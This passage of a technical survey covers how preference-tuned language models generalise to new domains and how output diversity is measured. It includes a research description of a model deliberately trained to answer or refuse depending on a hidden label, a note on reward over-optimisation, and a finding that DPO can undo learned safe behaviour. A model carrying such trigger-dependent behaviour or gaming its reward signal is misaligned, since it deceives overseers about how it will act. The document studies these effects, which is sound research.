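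A second set of experiments used OPT, another family of Meta models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. These experiments split the Reddit data itself, for example by training on short posts and testing on long ones, or by training on one forum about relationships and testing on the other forums. At the largest size, best-of-N again beat RLHF, which beat SFT, and larger RLHF models had smaller gaps. However, the judge was a reward model trained on the full Reddit data. Best-of-N and RLHF both optimise for the score of a similar reward model trained on part of that data, so this test probably favoured them.

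Nobody yet knows why RLHF held up better on the hardest instructions. Kirk and colleagues mention two hypotheses but tested neither. The first draws on older work on reinforcement learning, in which agents that practised in situations they had reached themselves sometimes generalised better than agents that only copied examples. RLHF resembles this kind of practice, while SFT resembles copying. For the second, Yoav Goldberg has suggested that SFT can train a model to state things that conflict with what it has already learned, whereas RLHF rewards answers the model can already produce. Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF improved win rates but greatly reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt.

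### More methods and more kinds of change

A developer may have example texts from a new domain but no preference judgments for them. Karouzos and colleagues tested preference tuning in this situation. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, they compared SFT with five preference methods: DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) doesn't need pairs. It learns from single answers with the label "desirable" or "undesirable". For each answer it computes

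$$s=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z_0\right)$$

where *z*<sub>0</sub> is the average KL divergence from the reference model. The loss is 1 − σ(*s*) for a desirable answer and 1 − σ(−*s*) for an undesirable one, so training raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second, relative to the model's overall drift.

ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) has no reference model. It combines imitation of the winning answer with a term that compares the odds of the two answers, where the odds of an answer with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*):

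$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log \pi(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Karouzos and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which gave the first term much more weight. Because the loss includes imitation, ORPO can combine SFT and preference tuning in one stage.

The researchers tested three changes of domain. The first was again from Reddit summaries to news summaries. The second was from answers on AskEngineers, a Reddit engineering forum, to answers on AskCulinary, a Reddit cooking forum. In the third, the models were trained on preferences about cybercrime requests and then tested on requests involving violence and physical harm. The researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool to check the safety of the answers to harmful requests, and GPT-5-nano to judge the rest.

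Here are some of Llama's summarization results. The last column gives one minus the average similarity in meaning between 16 summaries of the same news article, so a higher number means more variety.

| Training | Reddit win rate | News win rate | Gap | Variety on news |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | 0.46 |
| SFT on Reddit, then DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 | 0.24 |
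| SFT on Reddit, then PPO on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 | 0.21 |
| SFT on Reddit, then GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 0.35 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6% | 57.3% | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| SFT on Reddit and news, then DPO on Reddit | 87.7% | 68.5% | 19.2 | 0.21 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps that DPO over-specialises in the training domain, while GRPO prevents this. DPO's gap is more than eight times GRPO's. DPO's Bradley-Terry score also fell by 1.86 between Reddit and news, whereas SFT's fell by 0.96, so DPO's large gap isn't just an effect of the percentage scale.

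On news, however, DPO, PPO and GRPO scored within two points of one another. All three gained 22 to 24 points over the SFT model they started from, without being trained on any preferences about news. DPO also scored 27 points higher than GRPO on Reddit. A developer choosing one of these models for both kinds of text would have good reason to take DPO, despite its large gap. PPO's negative gap is not an advantage, because it came from a 15-point loss on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to PPO's unstable training.

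The contrast between DPO and GRPO also depends on the model. With OLMo, DPO trained only on Reddit had a gap close to zero, and GRPO's was 8.3 points. When the SFT stage used news summaries instead, DPO's gap grew to 30.6 points and GRPO's to 15.9.

There is still good reason to expect DPO to be more sensitive to new inputs. It is an offline method, so it keeps strengthening whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones in a fixed set of pairs, whereas GRPO and PPO train on answers that change with the model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) gives more direct evidence by comparing how well DPO's implied reward and an ordinary reward model pick the preferred answer. The researchers trained both on Reddit summaries and tested them on news, and separately tested them on answers from different models. DPO's implied reward did worse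 under both kinds of change. The experiment used only one small model, Gemma-2B, and tested the ranking of answers, so it doesn't show how good DPO's own answers would be.

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for the same weakness. In its toy case, answers lie along a line, with the model's most likely answer at one point and the best answer at another. When the two points differ, the weight that DPO gives to an answer can peak outside the stretch between them. Updates then become biased if the training pairs are spread evenly along the line. Real answers don't lie along a line, so the example illustrates how DPO could fail but doesn't predict how often it will.

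SFT mattered about as much as the preference method. Adding news summaries to the SFT stage raised Llama's news win rate from 36.1% to 57.3% without preference tuning. Applying DPO afterwards raised it further to 68.5%, the best news result without artificial preferences. Applying DPO to the base model without SFT gave a win rate of 85.2% on Reddit but only 38.3% on news.

The order of training also mattered. Llama won 56.4% of news comparisons when SFT on news came before SFT on Reddit, but only 35.2% when the order was reversed. It's odd that the model was worse at summarising news when it was trained on news last. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the later training on news erased some of the summarising skill the model had learned from Reddit.

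### Preferences made by a larger model

The highest win rates came from pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model supplies the missing preferences. Karouzos and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the teacher and proceeded as follows:

1. They took a news article for which they had a reference summary but no preference judgments.
2. They asked the teacher for three summaries of it.
3. They labelled every non-empty summary from the teacher as a winner and the reference summary as the loser. Nobody compared the two.
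4. They converted the result into whatever each method needs. SFT copied the teacher's summaries, DPO and ORPO used the pairs, and KTO split the pairs into single answers. For PPO and GRPO, the pairs trained a reward model.

Both SFT and preference tuning used this artificial data. Llama's win rate on news rose to 83.4% with SFT alone, 83.0% with KTO, 82.4% with ORPO, 80.2% with GRPO and 78.5% with DPO. So preference tuning did not improve on plain imitation of the teacher. A tenth of the data worked about as well as all of it, giving 83.7% for SFT and 77.1% for DPO.

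Part of the improvement could come from copying a better writer. To check this, the researchers had the same teacher write summaries of Reddit posts and trained on those instead. The domain of the examples mattered much more than the quality of the teacher. DPO's win rate on news rose from 58.1% with the original Reddit data to 62.9% with the teacher's Reddit summaries, and using the teacher's news summaries added another 15.6 points. SFT's win rate was 44.2% with the teacher's Reddit summaries and 83.4% with its news summaries.

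These win rates probably exaggerate the benefit for readers. Training always treats the reference summary as the worse of the two, and the test then measures how often a model's summary beats a reference summary. The judge, GPT-5-nano, also strongly favored the teacher's text, choosing it over the original 96.5% of the time for news and 97.5% for cooking in a check of 200 artificial pairs. A student that copies the teacher closely will therefore score well with this judge whether or not people like its summaries as much.

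Pseudo-labelling also removed most of the variety in Llama's output. On the scale in the table above, Llama scored 0.07 after SFT, DPO or KTO on pseudo-labelled data, and 0.08 after ORPO. SFT on the original news summaries scored 0.30. This is a fairer baseline than the one Karouzos and colleagues use, SFT on Reddit (0.46), because it trains on the same articles. Some of the drop from 0.46 therefore came from learning to write news summaries, and the rest from learning to write them like the teacher. A score for variety in wording also fell, from 0.77 with the original news summaries to 0.51 with the teacher's.

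The stock phrases described earlier also came from the teacher, which used them in 10.5% of its own summaries.

PPO and GRPO kept more variety, scoring 0.22 and 0.25. GRPO combined a news win rate of 80.2% with nearly as much variety as SFT on the original summaries. Karouzos and colleagues credit training on the model's own answers and the KL penalty. The KL penalty is a doubtful explanation, because it keeps the model close to the SFT model trained on the teacher's summaries. That model scored only 0.07, so the penalty should have kept variety low. Training on a model's own answers doesn't always preserve variety either. When Llama trained only on Reddit, PPO ended up with slightly less variety than DPO.

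### Cooking questions and harmful requests

On the engineering and cooking forums, the gaps were small in either direction. Before any tuning, Llama won 54.6% of comparisons on engineering questions and 61.4% on cooking questions. Pseudo-labelling raised its win rate on cooking questions from around 60% to between 72% and 76%.

Small gaps don't necessarily mean that the models had adapted to the new forum. One user asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey. A model trained on engineering answers discussed fat, smoke and the risk of fire, while models that had seen cooking answers mentioned stock and gravy. The ordinary judge accepted both styles. Karouzos and colleagues then told the judge to mark down engineering jargon and reward answers that sounded like a professional cook. DPO trained only on engineering answers fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while DPO with pseudo-labels rose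 from 75.5% to 79.0%. The changes are modest, but they suggest that a general-purpose judge can miss some of what goes wrong when a model moves to a new setting.

The safety tests had more extreme results. After SFT on cybercrime examples, only 39% to 42% of answers to violent requests were safe. With KTO applied directly to OLMo, 76.5% of these answers were safe, compared with 58.1% for DPO. With pseudo-labels, Llama answered more than 95% of violent requests safely under every method except PPO.

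The teacher had instructions to decline harmful requests and offer safe alternatives, so its answers showed the student what to do. The original preference pairs only record which of two answers is safer, and the safer one may still be harmful. This contrast could explain much of the difference. The score counts only answers the moderation tool doesn't flag, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

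Preference tuning can undo safe behaviour a model has learned. After SFT on the teacher's answers, 95.6% of OLMo's answers to violent requests were safe. Adding DPO on pairs containing the same teacher's answers lowered this to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO did not have this effect.

### The same question in different words

Another test of robustness is whether the quality of a model's answers stays the same when a request is reworded. A researcher can measure this as a generalisation gap between two versions of the same questions. The questions are equally difficult, so any drop in quality comes from the wording. The researcher also needs repeated answers to the original wording, because a model that samples its answers will vary them even for the same prompt.

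In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that fails such a test completely. They gave Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, the same multiple-choice science questions after either the label "Distribution: A" or the label "Distribution: B". They used SFT to teach the model two patterns of behaviour: Alice, which answers correctly after label A and refuses after label B, and Bob, which does the reverse. After SFT, the model followed each pattern about half the time.

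Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers on questions with label A only. Accuracy with label A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy with label B fell from 40% to zero. Training with label B instead had the opposite effect. The model retained its knowledge of science, since it could still answer the same questions under the label used in training.

The mathematics behind this is simple. If *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the time that the model follows pattern *i*, then the model is a mixture:

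$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

If a model is treated as a mixture of behaviour patterns, in which pattern *i* has share *w<sub>i</sub>* and earns average reward *r<sub>i</sub>* on the training prompts, its average reward in training is the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>*. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, if training adjusts only the shares, every pattern with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. Behaviour on other prompts doesn't affect which pattern survives. If several patterns tie for the highest reward, training increases the advantage of whichever was most common at the start. A model could therefore perform perfectly in training and still end up with a pattern that fails on other prompts.

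The same effect appeared in larger models, including Gemma 3 27B, and when the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of questions. In another version, the model had labels for the years 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 improved its answers for that year, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 fixed its performance for that year but not for 2027.

These experiments show that training on one wording can ruin performance on another, but not how often this happens. The researchers deliberately put the two patterns into the model, and they say that natural failures probably look different. They also rewarded correct answers rather than answers people preferred. A more realistic test would use ordinary paraphrases and compare the same model before and after preference tuning.

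### Can the reward model keep up?

PPO, GRPO and best-of-N all depend on a reward model, which can also receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argued that this is more serious for a reward model than for the model it trains. If the reward model still works, further training can sometimes repair the tuned model, but if the reward model is wrong, further training pushes the tuned model toward the wrong goal. The paper also gives an early example of over-optimisation, in which an Atari-playing agent's score from a fixed reward model rose while its real game score collapsed.

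A reward model can have to score answers to new kinds of prompts, as when Kirk and colleagues moved from Reddit to news. It also has to score new kinds of answers to familiar prompts during training, because the language model keeps changing. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on its training data and on answers from the model optimised against it. By this definition, the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured is a failure to generalise.

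More data of the same kind may not solve this. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that even with unlimited data, the best-fitting reward model can depend on which answers people compared. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 70% to 30%. No single score per answer can represent these preferences. If most of the comparisons are A against B and B against C, the reward model will rank A first and C last, and wrongly predict that people prefer A to C. A different mix of comparisons would produce a different ranking. The paper proposes using a preference model instead, which takes two answers and predicts which one people prefer. In the ideal case this removes the dependence, but with limited data the preference model will still be less accurate on unfamiliar answers. A reward model also avoids the problem if one score per answer can represent people's preferences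 and it has enough data on all the answers.

Preferences also vary between users. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to these differences. The benchmark has 1,097 items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety, with four answers to each prompt in different styles. A reward model has to choose the answer that suits a particular preference. The best of 24 leading reward models chose correctly 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Most benchmarks assume that everyone wants the same kind of answer, so a reward model can do well on them and still choose wrongly for many people. The low score doesn't mean that these models would fail on news summaries, since adapting to different users is a separate skill.

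Preferences in a new setting may also concern a different goal. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies this with "weak-to-strong" training, in which a weaker model learns from preference data and then supplies the training labels for a stronger one. Its experiments use three datasets about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, which makes it possible to distinguish a change of dataset with the same goal from a change of goal. A change of goal is harder to interpret because a detailed answer to a dangerous question may be both more helpful and more harmful. A reward model that learned only about helpfulness could therefore pick the wrong answer while applying its training correctly.

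### What theory can guarantee

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a limit on how far a model tuned on *n* prompts can fall short of the best possible model across all other prompts from the same source. They measure performance by the KL-penalised RLHF objective, where higher is better.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The true reward must be a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, such as length or tone, and both the features and the weights must be bounded. The true reward must also be available during training, so there are no errors from a reward model. The training prompts must cover the features well enough that the part of any feature vector the data give no information about shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

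Li and colleagues divide the shortfall into three parts, which come from the luck of which prompts are in the training set, stopping training before it reaches the optimum, and the difference between performance on the training prompts and on all prompts. They bound the last part using uniform stability, which is the most that replacing one training prompt can change the objective on any prompt. If no single training prompt has much effect, the model can't have overfit its training set by much.

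For a model that reaches the optimum on its training prompts, the bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many prompts therefore halve it. For gradient ascent, which uses all the prompts at each of *T* steps, the bound is of order

$$T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$$

The first term becomes *T*<sup>−1/8</sup> for stochastic gradient ascent, which estimates each step from a sample. Halving that term would take 256 times as many steps, so the bound is a poor guide to how long to train.

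They prove a stronger result when the training prompts provide information about every feature. Beyond a certain number of prompts, training recovers the true weights exactly, with high probability. Because the rewards contain no noise, the true weights give the best possible result on every prompt, and therefore on any training set. Enough variety among the prompts rules out all other weights.

Li and colleagues present their bounds as evidence for why RLHF generalises in practice. The bounds help explain why a model tuned on some Reddit posts can do well on others. But they assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so they give no guarantee for news articles or any other new domain.

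## How is the diversity of generated text measured?

To measure diversity, a researcher has to decide which texts to compare and what counts as a difference between them. Studies of preference tuning compare either many answers to one prompt or single answers to many prompts, and they score differences in wording, meaning or logic. These choices matter because one metric can rise while another falls on the same set of texts.

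### One prompt or many

Kirk and colleagues sampled *K* = 16 answers to each of *N* = 500 prompts. Let *y<sub>i,j</sub>* be the *j*th answer to prompt *i*, and let *D* be any metric that gives a set of texts a single score. They then defined two kinds of diversity:

$$\text{per-input}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D\big(\{y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,K}\}\big),\qquad \text{across-input}=D\big(\{y_{1,1},\,y_{2,1},\dots,y_{N,1}\}\big)$$

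Per-input diversity is the diversity among the answers to a single prompt, averaged over all prompts. Across-input diversity is the diversity among answers to different prompts, calculated from only the first answer to each of the 500 prompts.

A model that always gives the same answer to the wine-stain question, and has its own fixed answer to every other question, has no per-input diversity but may have plenty across inputs. Users notice a lack of per-input diversity when they ask for a second attempt, and a lack of across-input diversity when they read many outputs, as with the news summaries that kept opening with "The article discusses".

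Across-input scores also depend on the prompts. Any model that stays on topic will give answers about wine stains and the Cold War that differ in meaning, so it will score highly on a metric of semantic diversity. Repeated phrases are easier to detect across prompts than repeated ideas.

### Wording

The simplest metrics count *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. The distinct-*n* score divides the number of different *n*-grams in a set of texts by the total number. "Rinse it in cold water" and "Soak it in cold water" together contain ten words, six of them different, so their distinct-1 score is 0.6. Replacing the second sentence with "Run the fabric under a chilly tap" raises the score to 1, although the advice is nearly the same.

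The score also falls as texts get longer, because a longer text reuses more of its words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed expectation-adjusted distinct *n*-grams (EAD) to correct this. EAD divides the number of different tokens, *U*, by the number one would expect if every token in a vocabulary of size *V* were equally likely. For a set of *C* tokens in total,

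$$\mathrm{EAD}=\frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Studies usually average this over runs of one to five tokens.

The adjustment does very little for small sets of short answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000, sixteen answers of 100 tokens each contain 1,600 tokens, of which about 1,575 are expected to be distinct. EAD is then less than 2% higher than the plain ratio. Real text reuses common words far more than the formula assumes, so most of the bias against longer answers remains. For sixteen answers of 2,000 tokens, the adjustment raises the score by about 35%. Liu and colleagues tested the adjustment on sets of 2,000 sentences, where it has more effect, but found that EAD still fell with length on text from Twitter. They advise checking it on the training data before using it.

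An *n*-gram score also counts repetition within a single answer, so a set of sixteen completely different stories will score poorly if each story keeps repeating its own sentences.

### Meaning

To compare meanings, researchers usually convert each answer to an embedding with a model such as Sentence-BERT and take the average distance between pairs:

$$D_{\text{emb}}=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

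Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of answer *i*, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The variety scores given earlier for news summaries are distances of this kind. Two paraphrases get a distance near 0 even if they share few words, whereas a measure based on *n*-gram counts would rate them as different.

The distance depends on what the embedding model treats as similar. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test with metaphors about time, answers with different ideas were typically only about 0.3 apart. Another embedding model could give a different figure, and one that responds to style might place formal and casual versions of the same idea far apart.

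### Contradiction and entailment

Embeddings can also place opposite statements close together when they share a subject and most of their words, as in "rinse it in cold water" and "never rinse it in cold water." In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) proposed a metric that instead uses a natural language inference (NLI) model. Given two sentences, the model estimates the probability that one follows from the other (entailment), that they conflict (contradiction), or that neither is true (neutral).

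Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, calculated NLI diversity in the following way:

1. They matched sentences by position, so that the first sentence of one answer met the first sentence of another.
2. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment.
3. They repeated this with the two answers in reverse order, since A can imply B without B implying A, and averaged the two results.
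4. They averaged over all pairs and subtracted the result from 1.

A score of 0 means the answers all imply one another, a score of 1 means they are neutral on average, and a score above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments. If the model assigns the two statements about cold water a 5% chance of entailment and an 80% chance of contradiction in both directions, the pair scores 1.75. Two sentences about unrelated methods would score about 1.

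A contradiction can therefore raise the score more than a new idea can. This makes sense for political opinions, but when two statements about a safe dose of medicine conflict, one is usually wrong. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether one of their models, which scored above 1 on contested topics, was expressing several viewpoints or was incoherent.

Long answers are also harder to compare, because NLI models learn from single sentences. If sentences are matched by position, the model can label two answers neutral when they make the same points in a different order, so they seem more varied than they are. Kirk and colleagues instead sampled sentences from the answers, which makes the result depend more on chance.

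### The effective number of answers

The effective number of groups, a measure from ecology, shows how many different answers a model gave, which an average distance such as 0.4 does not. Wright and colleagues calculated it for factual claims. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts the measure so that it can be calculated from the similarity between each pair of texts, without dividing them into groups.

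For *n* answers, the calculation starts with an *n* × *n* table of similarities, with 1 for each answer's similarity to itself. Dividing every entry by *n* and finding the eigenvalues λ<sub>*i*</sub> of the resulting matrix gives *n* numbers that add up to 1. Roughly, each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

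It ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to *n*, when no two have anything in common.

Suppose sixteen answers fall into two groups, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. There are 120 pairs. If the groups have eight answers each, 64 pairs cross between them, so the average distance is 64/120, or 0.53. The eigenvalues that aren't zero are the groups' shares, ½ and ½, which gives a Vendi score of 2. If the split is 15 and 1, only 15 pairs cross, and the average distance falls to 0.125. The shares are now 15/16 and 1/16, and the Vendi score is about 1.26. The table adds some more varied sets:

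| Sixteen answers | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Groups of 15 and 1 | 0.125 | 1.26 |
| Two groups of 8 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Four groups of 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Eight groups of 2 | 0.93 | 8 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 16 |

Increasing the kinds of answer from eight to sixteen doubles the Vendi score but adds only 0.07 to the average distance. Friedman and Dieng consider this loss of sensitivity a weakness of average distances. They also show that the Vendi score depends on whether properties vary independently. For example, it is higher when a set of objects includes every combination of shape and colour, while an average of similarities may not reflect this.

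Real answers to the same prompt are usually related, which makes the "effective number" harder to interpret. If sixteen answers contain sixteen different ideas but every pair has a similarity of 0.7, the Vendi score is only about 3.9. Two equally common ideas with that similarity give 1.5. A Vendi score of 2 therefore doesn't mean that the answers contain two ideas, although a fall from 4 to 2 still indicates a substantial loss of diversity. Any faults in the embeddings also affect the Vendi score. Karouzos and colleagues calculate it from the same similarities as their average distance, and warn against treating agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

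### Answers that a user would find different

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same.

Their benchmark has 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. They wrote 100 of these themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle", and selected 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers also labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with the human label 79% of the time.

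A model is scored by sampling ten answers to a prompt and sorting them into classes. A classifier compares each new answer with one random member of each existing class. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The score, distinct<sub>*k*</sub>, is the number of classes among *k* answers. With a perfect classifier, a set of 16 answers split 8 and 8 between two classes would score 2, and so would a set split 15 and 1, because the score ignores how many answers are in each class.

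The classifier's errors can greatly affect low scores. If it wrongly separated equivalent answers in one comparison out of five, and its errors were independent, ten equivalent answers would on average count as about two distinct answers. It is unclear from the 79% accuracy how many errors are of this kind, and a test of 100 pairs is too small to estimate the rate precisely. The classifier was also trained on open-ended prompts rather than maths problems. For solutions to maths problems, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) used a separately trained classifier, which was right on 89% of 200 held-out examples.

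Counting classes says nothing about whether the answers are any good, so Zhang and colleagues added a second score. They imagine a user who looks at one answer and then asks for another with probability *p* = 0.8 each time. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing, and any other answer has a quality *u<sub>i</sub>* from 1 to 10, based on a reward model:

$$\mathrm{utility}_k=\frac{1-p}{1-p^k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p^{\,i-1}\,\mathbb 1[\text{answer } i \text{ is new}]\;u_i$$

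A model scores 8 if it gives ten different answers, all of quality 8, but only about 1.8 if it gives the same quality-8 answer ten times.

Among the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, all now old, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B gave the largest number of distinct answers, averaging 6.74 out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged only 2.88, but its utility score was higher, at 3.27 against 2.81. A very small model can produce many different answers that few people would want. The utility score accounts for this, but it also reintroduces the weaknesses of reward models.

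### Do the metrics match human judgment?

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested metrics on texts whose diversity they had controlled. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt with content as different as possible, then to pick one of those responses and rephrase it five times, keeping its meaning. For each of three tasks, this produced 100 sets with high diversity of content and 100 with low diversity of content. Wording varied in every set. Other workers then rated the diversity of each set.

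The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the true label, high or low:

| | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completing three words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distinct *n*-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

With only two labels, even perfect separation would give a correlation of about 0.87, so the human ratings of story endings separated the labels almost perfectly. Classification accuracy is easier to interpret. The best cut-off on the human ratings classified 81% to 95% of sets correctly, compared with 79% to 90% for embedding distance and 67% to 77% for distinct *n*-grams. Guessing would get 50%. Embedding distance came close to human raters on replies but was clearly worse on the other tasks.

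Kirk and colleagues overstate this work's findings when they cite it as evidence that all three of their metrics match human judgment. Distinct *n*-grams did poorly at detecting differences in content, and Tevet and Berant's main experiments didn't include NLI diversity, which Stasaski and Hearst proposed later. *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) provides some separate support for NLI diversity. It compared possible replies to different kinds of remark in conversation. NLI diversity was high after questions and low after thanks or goodbyes, as one would expect, and it distinguished the kinds of remark better than Sentence-BERT did.

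Liu and colleagues checked EAD against crowd workers' ratings of ten dialogue systems. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.62 on everyday conversations and 0.65 on film subtitles, compared with 0.42 and 0.62 for the unadjusted score. Ten systems is a small sample for estimating a correlation, and the researchers discarded ratings from workers who disagreed too much with the average. The replies were also only about eight to eleven words long.

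*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt average embedding distance, the most common metric of diversity in meaning. The study compared 21 metrics on three properties: how many categories a dataset contains, how evenly its texts are divided among them, and how different the categories are. It varied one property at a time, in simulated data and in sentences from Wikipedia, and checked whether each metric ranked the datasets correctly. Average distance did fairly well on simulated data, but its correlation with the correct ranking fell by about half on the Wikipedia sentences. One possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that going from 10 equally common, unrelated categories to 50 raises the average distance only from 0.90 to 0.98.

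Su and colleagues advise against using average distance. Their best metric overall was Graph Entropy, which measures the structure of a network built from the embeddings, followed by the Vendi score. But no metric did well on everything, and results depended on the embedding model. Average distance detected both the number of categories and their balance poorly with one embedding model and reasonably well with another.

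However, their datasets had 10,000 items each, and the real texts were single sentences on many topics, which is closer to across-input diversity than to sixteen long answers to one question. Average distance does fall sharply when a model moves from giving several answers to nearly always giving one, as in the example of 15 and 1. It is therefore a reasonable way to detect severe collapse, but it works poorly for comparing models that are both quite varied.

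### Settings that change the score

Tevet and Berant used sets of five short, human-written responses, and found that workers struggled to judge sets of more than ten. Preference-tuned models often write several paragraphs, and studies commonly score sixteen answers at once, so it is unclear how well the results from human judges apply there. For example, a long answer can combine several methods for removing a stain, and a single embedding of the whole answer may not capture which ones it includes.

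The models being compared may also write answers of different lengths. Kirk and colleagues' RLHF models, for example, wrote longer answers, which would lower an *n*-gram diversity score even if the ideas were just as varied. Reporting average length, or cutting answers to the same length before comparing them, helps to separate differences in length from differences in diversity, although cutting an answer may remove the part that makes it different from the others.

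Diversity scores also depend on the sampling temperature. Kirk and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 and also excluded the least likely tokens, so their scores aren't comparable with the others. Developers recommend different settings for different models, so using the same settings for all of them, though it seems fair, may misstate the variety users get. The base model in the Karouzos study has a recommended temperature of 1, so its users would probably get more variety than the study measured.

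Raising the temperature doesn't necessarily produce new ideas. Tevet and Berant varied it from 0.2 to 1.2 and found that distinct *n*-grams tracked the change more closely than human ratings of diversity did. They conclude that temperature mainly affects wording. One story ended with "It was a fire" at low, medium and high temperatures, and the high temperature mostly added nonsense. However, their models were much weaker than current ones.

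Any metric that ignores quality can give nonsense a high diversity score, because random words have few repeated *n*-grams and unrelated sentences have distant embeddings. Human raters make the opposite mistake, giving varied but badly written sets low diversity scores, so Tevet and Berant had to tell them to ignore quality. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. Another option is effective semantic diversity, which counts differences in meaning only among answers that are good enough to use.

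The number of samples limits what any score can measure. An answer that a model gives 1% of the time has a 15% chance of appearing among sixteen samples. If a model has 100 equally likely, unrelated answers, sixteen samples will contain about 15 of them and 100 samples about 63. Counts of distinct answers and Vendi scores therefore tend to rise with the number of samples, while *n*-gram scores tend to fall because words start to repeat. An advantage of the average distance between pairs is that its expected value does not change with the number of samples.

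### When the metrics disagree

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of Olmo 3 from successive stages of training. One set of prompts came from WritingPrompts, a collection of short-story ideas. The study scored the stories with EAD and embedding distance, and higher scores mean more variety on both. Between the base model and the finished Think version, which reasons before it answers, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

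Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned model expresses much the same content in varied wording. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, which supports the claim about content, though it uses the same embeddings. EAD may have risen partly because the tuned model repeated itself less within each story. Base models often repeat themselves in long outputs, and EAD counts repetition within a story as well as between stories. Karouzos and colleagues report that length doesn't explain how the models rank on diversity, but two stories of equal length can differ greatly in how much they repeat. Scoring repetition within each story separately would show whether it contributed to the rise in EAD.

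The finished Think model scored 1.12 on NLI diversity for these prompts, so its stories still contradicted each other more than they agreed. This is weak evidence of variety in fiction, because two stories can contradict each other merely because the hero has a different job in each.

Embedding distance and EAD can also disagree in the opposite direction. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the last stage of Think's training raised embedding distance from 0.118 to 0.146 but lowered EAD from 0.69 to 0.65. EAD alone would suggest that diversity fell at this stage and rose greatly on the stories.

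## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage of training?

Most studies find that language models give less varied answers after tuning, but they disagree about which training stage causes the loss. The disagreement goes back to 2022, when a forum post attributed a model's behaviour to RLHF, although OpenAI had tuned that model by another method. Later experiments found large losses from RLHF, from DPO and from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the example answers used in SFT.

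### The dispute over "mode collapse"

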